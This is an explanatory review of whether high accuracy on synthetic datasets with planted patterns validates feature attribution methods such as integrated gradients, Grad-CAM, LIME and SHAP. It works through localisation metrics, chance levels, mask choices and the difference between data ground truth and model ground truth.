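# Does high accuracy on synthetic pattern datasets validate feature attribution methods?

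## Attribution methods, planted evidence and what accuracy measures

A feature attribution method scores each part of an input for its contribution to a neural network's output. The parts are pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph, words in a text, and moments in time in a sensor recording. The scores for one input make up an attribution map, which people usually draw as a heatmap over the input. Developers use these maps to find faults in their networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggest in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a doctor could also use them to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

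Attribution maps are easy to make but hard to check. If a map for a photograph of a bird marks the branch and not the bird, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the network recognises this species by its branch. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished a misbehaving method from a misbehaving network, so they relied instead on axioms, which are conditions that any sensible method should meet.

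Other researchers change the data instead. They build synthetic benchmarks, artificial datasets in which they insert the pattern that decides the label. They train a network until it labels nearly every unseen example correctly, then check whether the attribution maps mark where they put the pattern. They reason that an accurate network has learned the right thing, so a bad map must be the method's fault. But accuracy measures the network, and whether it can support a conclusion about the method depends partly on what the method computes.

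### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest family uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is S(I) = wᵀI + b: multiply every pixel by its weight, add up the products, add a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, with weights

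w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. It measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit there, even though it alone raised the output.

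Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence (for images they suggest a black one). The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output and i numbers the features. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), and in the example above x now receives its full credit of 1. But somebody has to choose the baseline x′, and the scores depend on that choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), shows this for the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, since only x₂ changes along the path. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*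 (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) lists black images, several kinds of noise and blurred images among the baselines in use, and cites several studies in which a different baseline produced a very different map.

Class activation maps start from inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, small grids that register where in the image some visual pattern occurs. In Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues' *Grad-CAM* (2016), the weight αₖ of feature map Aᵏ is the gradient of the class score with respect to Aᵏ, averaged over the grid, and the attribution map is

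L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The ReLU keeps only the places that count in favour of the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so the map is coarse when enlarged to the size of the picture. The older method, CAM, gives the same map, but only for networks with one particular kind of final layer.

LIME ignores the inside of the network altogether. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They switch off random selections of the pieces, record the network's output each time, and fit a simple model g to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few pieces. The fit minimises

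L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where L is the squared error between g and the network f, πₓ gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated models. The weights in g are the scores.

Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to features under the name SHAP. The score of feature i is

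φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output to expect from the network when only the features in S are known. Put more simply: reveal the features one by one in random order, note how far the expected output jumps when i appears, and average the jump over all orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only this one satisfies three conditions together. The scores must add up to the output, missing features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the network changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also found the weighting that turns LIME's regression into a Shapley calculation.

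These methods can give different maps for the same network and input even when none of them has made a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole output, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley rule gives each feature ½, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed from the baseline. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey hold that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions. So one method cannot simply serve as the standard for judging the rest, which makes a reference from outside the methods attractive.

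### How researchers plant the evidence

The standard recipe for time series fits in one equation. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes a software package of that name which builds each artificial series as

x = n + f.

Here n is a background, such as random noise or a seasonal wave, and f is the planted evidence, a class-specific pattern that is zero outside a chosen time window. For each series, the package stores the window as a mask, a row of numbers that are one inside the window and zero elsewhere.

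Baer's worked example has two classes of time series, each 100 steps long with background Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Series in one class contain a smooth pulse of height 3, and those in the other contain a burst of oscillation with amplitude 3 and a period of ten steps. Either pattern occupies 30 steps at a random position, so position doesn't indicate the class. The package generates 200 series for training and 50 for testing. The user trains a network, runs an attribution method on the test series, and uses the package to compute localisation, the degree to which the map's high scores fall inside the mask.

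For images, researchers usually paste the pattern over the background instead of adding it. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with random colour, size, rotation and position. The type of shape and whether it is filled determine which of six classes the image belongs to. All six classes use the same backgrounds, and the test images use scenes that don't appear in training. The mask is the set of pixels that the shape covers.

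### From an accurate network to a verdict on the method

The mask alone doesn't show what a trained network does, so researchers use accuracy to connect the two. Their argument consists of two inferences, which are worth examining separately because either can fail without the other.

The argument that the network uses the planted evidence has two premises: the network labels nearly all test inputs correctly, and only the planted evidence carries information about the label.

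The reasoning is that the network uses the planted evidence, so an attribution map is right if it highlights the area marked by the mask and wrong if it misses it.

Domeniconi and colleagues trained four networks of different designs, all of which reached about 99% test accuracy, and took this as a sign that the shape, not the background, drives the classification. They also call it "definitely an error" for a map to include the background. They scored ten attribution methods against the shape's mask, then used those scores to decide which of several automatic quality measures for attribution maps to trust. Much of this evaluation therefore depends on their inference from the 99% accuracy.

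Their reasoning is stronger than an appeal to accuracy alone. A network guessing among six equally common classes would be right about one time in six, so a network with 99% accuracy must get information about the label from somewhere, and the shared backgrounds were designed to provide none. But they judge background pixels irrelevant because the background does not predict the class in the data, and a pixel that predicts nothing can still affect a particular network's output. For instance, an outline is a contrast between the shape and whatever lies next to it, so a network that detects outlines will respond when the pixels just outside the shape change, and the mask labels those pixels as background.

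Baer is more cautious about inferring use from accuracy, describing it as a common assumption that an accurate network "likely relies on" the planted feature when nothing else separates the classes. Baer also notes that this inference can fail if the data generation process leaves an unintended difference between the classes, a shortcut, and the network learns it. The package's own example may contain a shortcut. It converts the data to z-scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A pulse raises the mean of a series, while an oscillation hardly changes it. If the package standardises each finished series separately, it lowers the background of the pulse series, so time steps outside the window carry a little information about the label even though the mask marks them as empty.

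The inference from use to correctness is also weak for maps that find the mask, because a method can find it without using the network at all. Baer's pulse stands three standard deviations above the noise, so a fake attribution method that returned the absolute value of the input would often put its highest scores inside the window. It would localise well on any network, even an untrained one. A hit is evidence for a method only to the extent that the method could not have achieved it by picking out whatever looks unusual in the input.

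### Accuracy belongs to the network

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network's label matches the true one. It is computed from the network, the inputs and the labels, without any attribution method. A network's accuracy is therefore the same whichever attribution method is applied to it, even one that returns random numbers.

Selvaraju and colleagues published results that show this, though on ordinary photographs and not on planted patterns. They applied three methods to one trained network, VGG-16: Grad-CAM, the gradient, and c-MWP, which passes a winner-take-all signal down through the network. They turned each map into a box around the object it marked and compared the boxes with ones people had drawn. For comparison they added CAM, which requires changing the network's final layers and retraining it.

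| Method | Network | Classification error (%) | Localisation error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 30.38 | 56.51 |
| Gradient | VGG-16 | 30.38 | 61.12 |
| c-MWP | VGG-16 | 30.38 | 70.92 |
| CAM | VGG-16, altered and retrained | 33.40 | 57.20 |

Classification error depends only on the network. For VGG-16 it is 30.38% whichever attribution method is used, while localisation error varies by more than 14 points across methods. CAM, applied to a less accurate network, also has a lower localisation error than two of the methods applied to VGG-16. Classification accuracy therefore could not have produced the ranking of the methods. These figures don't establish which method is most faithful, meaning which map best reflects what the output depends on, because a network may use the surroundings of an object.

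Attribution methods can also score very differently when the network is nearly perfect. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) trained a small network on artificial tables with three input features. It reached an F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, of 0.98. They applied six attribution methods to the network and compared the results with a reference map. Similarity scores ranged from 0.56 for LIME to 0.98 for the gradient. The gradient's high score is somewhat suspect because the reference was the change in output after lowering a feature by one step out of a hundred, which is close to being a gradient itself. Even so, the methods' scores varied widely on a single network with a single F1 score.

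Accuracy therefore cannot rank or validate attribution methods, but it can help justify using the mask as a reference. If a network classifies at chance level, a map that misses the planted evidence doesn't show that the method failed, because the network has probably learned nothing there for the method to find. High accuracy rules out that explanation. Only the comparison of maps with the mask then distinguishes the methods, and it is only as reliable as the case for the mask.

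The classifier's accuracy can become irrelevant when the reference does not come from planted evidence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derive theirs from interventions, which are controlled changes to one part of an input made to see how the output changes. They ran this kind of evaluation on a time-series classifier with an F1 score of only 0.63 and argued that the low score does no harm, because their reference is based on how the network uses its inputs, whether or not its predictions are correct.

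### Data ground truth and model ground truth

Both inferences involve a distinction that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw between two kinds of ground truth. The data ground truth is the set of features that, by construction, carry information about the label. The model ground truth is the set of features that a particular trained network uses, whether or not it has learned the relationship that the makers of the data intended. A mask records the data ground truth. Someone who concludes that a map misrepresents the network because it misses the mask is treating the mask as the model ground truth, on the assumption that an accurate network must use the features in the mask.

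A network can classify images accurately without using the evidence people expect it to use. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on these images can learn to rely on the cross. If it does, an attribution map that marks the cross is correct, but a doctor who expects it to mark the tumour will think the map is bad.

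It can also happen when the data contain no stray cross. In Baer's example, a network needs to detect only one of the two patterns. It could detect the pulse and assign every series without one to the oscillation class, in principle without error. For half the test series, the mask would then cover an oscillation that the network has never learned to recognise, and its decision would depend on the absence of a pulse anywhere in the 100 steps. It is not obvious what a correct map of an absence looks like, but there is no reason to expect it to match the window.

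People also use attribution methods to judge networks, which can help or do harm. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 22% of the posts contained that word, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the classifier should not be trusted despite its accuracy. Their conclusion relies on LIME, whereas a synthetic benchmark relies on the network to judge methods like LIME. Using the results of either procedure to justify the starting assumption of the other would be circular.

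Researchers disagree about how to avoid this circularity. Some hold that high accuracy on a carefully constructed dataset is good enough reason to trust that a network uses the planted evidence. Critics answer that an accurate network may use a shortcut or a fragment of the pattern, and that many networks can predict equally well while using their inputs differently. Statisticians call such a collection of networks a Rashomon set. Others write the network's rule by hand, or intervene on a trained network's inputs and measure what it uses, so they don't have to infer this from accuracy. Still others consider importance a property of the data, not the network. They therefore count a map as mistaken if it marks a suppressor variable, even one the network uses. A suppressor variable is a feature unrelated to the label that helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

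## Scoring an attribution map against a known location

Comparing an attribution map with a mask requires a rule that turns the two into a number. Some rules depend only on where the highest score lies, and others on the order or sizes of the scores, so the same map can pass under one rule and fail under another.

A small example shows this. A time series has ten steps, the planted evidence occupies steps 4 to 6, and an attribution method returns scores that add up to 1:

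| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| In the mask | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

In the formulas below, sᵢ is the score of position i, M is the set of positions in the mask, |M| is the number of positions in M (here 3) and D is the total number of positions (here 10).

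### One map, many scores

The simplest rule is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the mask and a miss otherwise. The score for a set of inputs is

hits / (hits + misses).

The example map peaks at step 7, so it misses.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed two metrics that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask:

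Σ_{i∈M} sᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

Here it is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40. A uniform map, with the same score everywhere, would get 0.30, because the mask covers three steps out of ten. Relevance rank accuracy ignores the sizes of the scores. It takes the K highest-scoring positions, where K = |M|, and counts how many are in the mask:

|top K ∩ M| / |M|

The top three steps are 7, 4 and 5. Two of them are in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 2/3.

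Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, use the attribution percentage of a set of features F:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i∈F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

When F is the mask and no score is negative, this equals relevance mass accuracy, so the example map gets 0.40 again. Zhou and colleagues use a broader F than the mask for one input, one that includes every place where the evidence for any class could have appeared.

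Precision is the share of the marked positions that belong in the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the map marks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, adapt both to continuous scores. They rescale each map to lie between −1 and 1, call the rescaled scores aᵢ, and compare them with ground-truth values gᵢ, which for a simple mask are 1 inside and 0 outside:

soft precision = Σᵢ |aᵢgᵢ| / Σᵢ |aᵢ|

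soft recall = Σᵢ |aᵢgᵢ| / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

Dividing the example map by its peak of 0.25 gives values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 inside the mask and a total of 4 over all steps. Soft precision is 1.6/4 = 0.40, the same as the mass accuracy. Soft recall is 1.6/3 = 0.53. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.46.

Baer's package also includes two metrics that treat the map as a detector of masked positions. AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random position inside the mask scores higher than a random position outside it, with ties counting half:

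AUC-ROC = Σ_{i∈M} Σ_{j∉M} [1(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½·1(sᵢ = sⱼ)] / (|M| × (D − |M|))

The example has 21 such pairs. The masked step wins 12 and ties 5, so the result is 14.5/21 = 0.69. AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve, comes from lowering a threshold through the scores and noting precision Pₙ and recall Rₙ at each level:

AUC-PR = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Including step 4 brings recall to 1/3 and precision to 1/2, and including step 5 brings both to 2/3. Recall reaches 1 only when the threshold falls to 0.05, which includes all ten steps and lowers precision to 0.3. The average precision is 0.49.

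Intersection over union, or IoU, needs a set B of marked positions, so somebody must first decide where to cut the map off:

IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

*Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019) marks the highest-ranked pixels, trying shares from 1% to 100% of the image, and counts an IoU of at least 0.5 as a detection. Marking the top two steps of the example map gives an IoU of 0.25, the top three give 0.50 and the top four give 0.40, so only the top three count as a detection.

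| Metric | Example map | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | depends on the rule for ties |
| Relevance mass accuracy, Attr%, soft precision | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AUC-PR | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| IoU, top three steps | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Soft recall | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| F1 of soft precision and recall | 0.457 | 0.462 |

For rank accuracy and IoU, the last column gives the average result of choosing at random among tied steps.

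### Why the scores disagree

The pointing game score depends on only one position in the map. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call it "extremely loose", since a single pixel inside the mask earns a hit regardless of the rest of the map. In the example, the same dependence makes it harsh, since one stray peak cancels two good scores.

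Rank accuracy and the two AUC metrics depend only on the order of the scores. If the method doubled the score at step 7 to 0.50, all three would stay the same, but mass accuracy would fall from 0.40 to 0.32. Soft recall would halve to 0.27, because the rescaling divides every score by the peak. Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more from input to input than rank accuracy did, and gave outliers as the reason. For integrated gradients, the standard deviation was 0.27 for mass accuracy and 0.18 for rank accuracy.

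Mass accuracy also falls when a map spreads low scores widely. The five unmasked steps that score 0.05 total 0.25, as much as the peak at step 7. In an image with tens of thousands of background pixels, low scores can add up to more than a sharp, correctly placed peak.

Soft recall rises as a map marks more of the input, and a map that marks everything has perfect recall. Zhou and colleagues therefore pair recall with precision when a method selects a set of features without ranking them. This doesn't always help, since in the example the uniform map has a slightly better F1 score even though it contains no information.

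The choice of metric matters less when methods differ greatly. Arras and colleagues got much the same ranking of methods from mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored best on both and Grad-CAM scored worst. LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, in proportion to each neuron's contribution.

### Mask size and the level of chance

A mass accuracy of 0.40 is hard to interpret without knowing that a uniform map would get 0.30. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses three sets of images with masks. The masks cover on average 29.7% of the image in pet photographs, 18.1% in X-rays of COVID infections and 1.4% in X-rays of collapsed lungs, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy about twenty times higher on the pets than on the collapsed lungs.

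Several researchers correct for this. Zhou and colleagues plot Attr% against the region's share of the image, so that a random map falls on the diagonal. Baer's package can normalise both AUC metrics for mask size. One way to normalise is to rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1, which turns the example's AUC-PR of 0.49 into 0.27.

AUC-ROC has a chance level of 0.5 for any mask, but it can be misleadingly high when the mask is small. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, 100 of them in the mask, and a map ranks 500 background pixels above all the masked ones. Each masked pixel still outranks 9,400 of the 9,900 background pixels, so the AUC-ROC is 0.95 even though the rank accuracy is zero.

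The area of the mask doesn't always give the right chance level, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that pointing at the centre of every picture scored 69.5% on one collection of photographs, while LRP scored 68.1% with one of their networks. On a subset with smaller objects and at least one distracting object, the centre point scored 42.6%. Synthetic benchmarks can remove the centre's advantage by planting the evidence at random positions.

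Large targets can also make a metric useless for telling methods apart. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM and its relative Grad-CAM++ had the highest pointing-game scores on most networks when the target was a box drawn around the object. A stricter version of the test, using exact pixel masks, showed that most of this lead came from saturation, meaning that a box is so easy to hit that a high score is weak evidence of how well a map locates the object.

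Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, measure the chance score instead of calculating it, by generating random maps with the same grid and cut-off as the real ones and scoring them the same way. On heart ultrasound videos, with the left ventricle as the target, the chance score was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid.

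### Signs, grids and margins

Many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. Mass accuracy needs non-negative scores, and researchers differ in how they convert the negative ones. If step 7 in the example had scored −0.25, taking absolute values would leave every result unchanged, but setting negative scores to zero would turn the pointing-game miss into a hit and raise the mass accuracy from 0.40 to 0.53.

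Taking absolute values works for finding which features matter in either direction, but it discards whether the method got the direction right. Cedro and Chlebus propose Dual-Polarity Precision, which keeps the sign by measuring the share of positive scores inside the mask and of negative scores outside it. This metric is appropriate only if an object's surroundings are evidence against its class, and an uninformative background is not. Zhang, Li and colleagues use test images in which the location of the counter-evidence is known. Their network outputs which of several colours covers the most pixels, so pixels of the other colours are evidence against its answer. They compare positive scores with the supporting pixels and negative scores with the opposing ones.

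Grad-CAM's grid is much coarser than most masks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had the same problem with CAM, whose maps were only 7 cells along the shorter side, so they widened every target by 15 pixels to make the comparison fairer. Han and Kim instead redrew the doctors' outline on the map's own 7 × 7 grid, counting a cell as masked if more than 20% of it lay inside the outline. Arras and colleagues kept fine masks, and Grad-CAM's mass accuracy rose from 0.09 on all their simple questions to 0.29 on those about large objects, while its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Other methods also scored higher on large objects, so the coarse grid explains only part of the increase.

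Some researchers widen the mask for another reason, to allow for networks that detect outlines. *XAI-Units* (2025) adds a 3-pixel border by default. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) widens its brain masks by 2 mm and also smooths the maps. A wider mask raises the chance level along with the score. Adding a 3-pixel border to a 20 × 20 pixel square increases its area by 69%.

Implementation details such as tie-breaking also affect the score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts a tie in the pointing game as a hit if any tied maximum lies inside the mask, so a uniform map never misses.

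Researchers can also tune a method on the benchmark itself. Colour images have three scores per pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging them, along with many variants of each method, and reported the best result for each. Integrated gradients reached a mass accuracy of 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with a black image. Someone applying the method to real data has no mask for choosing the better baseline, so their accuracy may be closer to 0.27.

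### Whole object or distinguishing part

Benchmark makers who know exactly where they put an object must still decide how much of it counts as evidence. Tjoa and Guan drew nine types of simple cell-like shapes and added a tenth class with no cell. Some types differ only in a detail, such as a bar across a round cell or the colour of a border. So their masks assign 0.9 to the distinguishing feature and 0.4 to the rest of the cell, which they call localisation.

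One study scales each attribution map to between −1 and 1 and sorts its pixels into five bands: strong support, weak support, neutral, weak opposition and strong opposition. A pixel counts as correct only if it falls into the same band in the map and the mask. The study repeats this with 56 threshold settings and records the average and best precision and recall.

The networks were 95% to 99% accurate on average, but the attribution maps generally had low recall. Most methods marked the edges of the cells and left the inside blank. Deconvolution, an older method that passes only positive signals back through the network, had higher recall but low precision because its maps were full of stray pixels.

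Low recall in this test may not be a fault. A network that tells two cells apart by the bar doesn't need the cell's body, so a faithful map would leave the body out. Tjoa and Guan remark that users need to know whether localisation counts as part of the explanation. Arras and colleagues object similarly to IoU, which is highest when a map covers the whole object, although a network may decide from part of it. Their own metrics require only that most of the score, or most of the highest scores, lie on the object.

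The choice of mask can change the result a lot. CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of Arras and colleagues, consists of questions about computer-drawn scenes with 3 to 10 objects, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71 and LRP 0.85 when the mask covered only the object the question was about, but 0.97 and 0.96 when it covered every object in the scene. The wider mask tests only whether a method avoids the empty background, while the narrow one tests whether it finds the right object, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

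### Why benchmarks keep only correct predictions

Arras and colleagues scored only the questions their network answered correctly, "to avoid noise in the evaluation stemming from false predictions". The maps explain the answer the network gave, so if the network confused two spheres, a faithful map would mark the wrong sphere and score badly against a mask of the right one. Without the filter, the network's mistake would count against the attribution method.

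The filter removed few of the simple questions, because the network answered 98.2% of them correctly. From the complex questions, which can involve several objects, Arras and colleagues also left out counting questions, on which accuracy fell as low as 72.2%. They left out questions about whether something exists if the answer was no, because there was no object to mark.

*Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* uses the same kind of filter. Its benchmark contains 1,000 images with a piece of a red panda pasted in, and two networks labelled all of them "red panda". The reasoning is that the pasted pixels must therefore contain the explanation.

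A filter that keeps only correct answers still lets lucky guesses through. CLEVR-XAI's objects come in only two sizes, so a network that guesses the size is right half the time. But at 98.2% accuracy, even if every error were a wrong guess between two options, only about 1.8% of all answers would be lucky guesses. Shortcuts are a bigger problem, because a network that reliably gets the right answer from something other than the planted evidence passes the filter every time.

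Filtering out wrong predictions also means that a benchmark doesn't show how well a method explains mistakes, which are often the reason developers want a map. A stricter filter raises the scores further. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers the network gave a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and that of integrated gradients from 0.71 to 0.75. They concluded that the score reflects the network's confidence as well as the quality of the method. Scores from benchmarks with different filters are therefore hard to compare.

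The original pointing game has no such filter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had each method locate the evidence for the true label, whether or not the network would have predicted that label.

### What agreement with the mask is evidence of

A high localisation score shows that a map agrees with a mask. The score is evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the masked region, and none of the formulas above includes the network's output. Han and Kim write that overlap compares a map with an annotation, and "neither term involves the model".

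The same attribution method can score very differently on different networks. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) compares a network that detects lung disease in X-rays with two variants, one trained to favour the inside of the masks and the other the outside. For one condition, a partly collapsed lung, all three classified about equally well, with an AUC of 0.83 or 0.84. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.11 on the original network, 0.58 on the inside variant and 0.03 on the outside variant. Someone who tested only one of these networks could have judged Grad-CAM fairly good or nearly useless, depending on which one they chose.

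A low score is just as ambiguous. Cedro and Chlebus found networks that classified well even though their attribution maps had localisation precision close to zero. The attribution method may have failed, or the network may have used something outside the mask.

Arras and colleagues tried to check that their network uses the right object by rescoring the methods on questions about colour alone, since only the object itself shows its colour. The scores hardly changed, with LRP moving from 0.85 to 0.87, and they took this as support for their masks. This support is weak because it relies on the attribution maps that the masks are supposed to test. They also acknowledge that the masks leave out the objects' shadows, which the network could use to recognise shapes.

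Han and Kim instead tested how changing the input affected the prediction. Their networks estimate from an ultrasound video how much of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They replaced the ventricle with pixels from elsewhere in the scan and, as a control, replaced an equal area in another place. For one network, a transformer called VideoMAE, the maps overlapped the ventricle at 3.55 times the chance level. But in 62% of cases, replacing the ventricle did not affect the prediction noticeably more than the control did, and neither did replacing the region the map had marked. In those cases the overlap was still 3.39 times chance. The amount of overlap was no better than chance at predicting whether the network depended on the ventricle in a given case.

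Such tests also have weaknesses. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only the two of 32 video frames that doctors had outlined, the share of cases with no noticeable effect rose from 62% to 95%. The network still received 30 frames that showed the ventricle.

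## The case for trusting an accurate network to use the planted evidence

Han and Kim had to alter ultrasound videos to find out what their networks depended on, because many things in a heart scan could help a network reach its estimate. Designers of a synthetic benchmark can arrange the data so that only one thing helps. If they succeed, they can learn a good deal from a network's accuracy about what it uses.

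### The single-cue argument

Divide each input into the planted evidence and everything else. Suppose that everything else is independent of the label, so that knowing it does not improve a guess, and that there are K equally common classes. Now take a network whose output depends only on everything else, and let q₁, …, q_K be the shares of inputs to which it gives each label. Its expected accuracy on new inputs is

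q₁ × 1/K + … + q_K × 1/K = 1/K,

because the shares add up to 1. A bigger network or longer training would not help, since everything else contains nothing to learn. So if a network scores far above 1/K on a large set of new inputs, its output must depend on the planted evidence.

Accuracy has to be measured on new inputs because deep networks can memorize randomly labelled training data. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that such a network still does no better than guessing on unseen data. The survey calls the whole procedure the controlled synthetic data check. The check requires that it be "reasonable to assume" that the network has learned the intended reasoning, and the survey recommends reporting the network's accuracy to support this assumption.

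*T-Explainer* (2024), which introduces an attribution method of the same name, argues that it is safer to assume a classifier uses the planted evidence when its accuracy is higher. The paper's classifiers reached 96% and 97.5% accuracy on artificial data with four features but only 83.5% on data with 20, so the assumption is less safe for the 20-feature results.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, applied the argument to time series of 150 steps. Both classes contain the same kind of pattern, such as a sine wave, but in one class it is twice as long or twice as high. They placed the pattern at random, as Baer's package does, and used different random seeds for the training and test series. Two network designs scored above 0.9 on each of eight datasets, except that one of them, InceptionTime, had an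 F1 score of only 0.7 on pulses that differed in height. That is still well above guessing, so the network must use some information from the pulses, but it misclassifies many of them.

### Six shapes on shared backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues designed their *Where's Waldo?* images around this argument, to make a network rely on the shape. The backgrounds are shared, so the scene does not indicate the class, and the test scenes are new, so remembering particular pictures does not help. Colour, size, rotation and position are random, which leaves the kind of shape as the only intended clue.

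The four networks that reached about 99% accuracy differ a lot in design. ResNet18, VGG11 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are convolutional, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that "we can reasonably assume" the regions the networks base their decisions on match the masks.

The low error rate strongly supports part of this conclusion. If the network gave the same answer for all six shapes at a given place, size and angle in a scene, it would be wrong for five of them. With an overall error rate of 1%, this can happen for at most about 1.2% of the combinations of scene and placement. For nearly every combination, the answer therefore depends on which shape is there.

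The claim that the answer depends on the pixels in the mask needs further support. A mask of the pixels that the shape covers leaves out others that the network may need, such as those just outside the outline, the empty corners that distinguish a circle from a square, and the background inside an unfilled circle.

Arras and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their scenes of computer-drawn objects. They gave every scene the same plain grey surface, which is uninformative in itself, but a network could still recognise an object's shape from the empty space around it. This is harder when objects stand close together or partly hide one another, as theirs often do. They say the crowding "largely reduces" such strategies, but they don't claim that it removes them.

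Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset lacks the variety of natural scenes, and they plan to add more kinds of objects and more complex backgrounds. These additions would make the benchmark more realistic, but each could also introduce something other than the planted evidence that varies with the class.

### When the rest of the picture also predicts the label

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut ten kinds of objects, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into photographs of ten kinds of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images of each pairing. On these images, they trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so by the single-cue argument, the object network must use the object and the scene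 network must use the scene.

Yang and Kim checked this by removing one or the other:

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene with no object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%, so each network lost everything when it lost the part that the argument says it must use.

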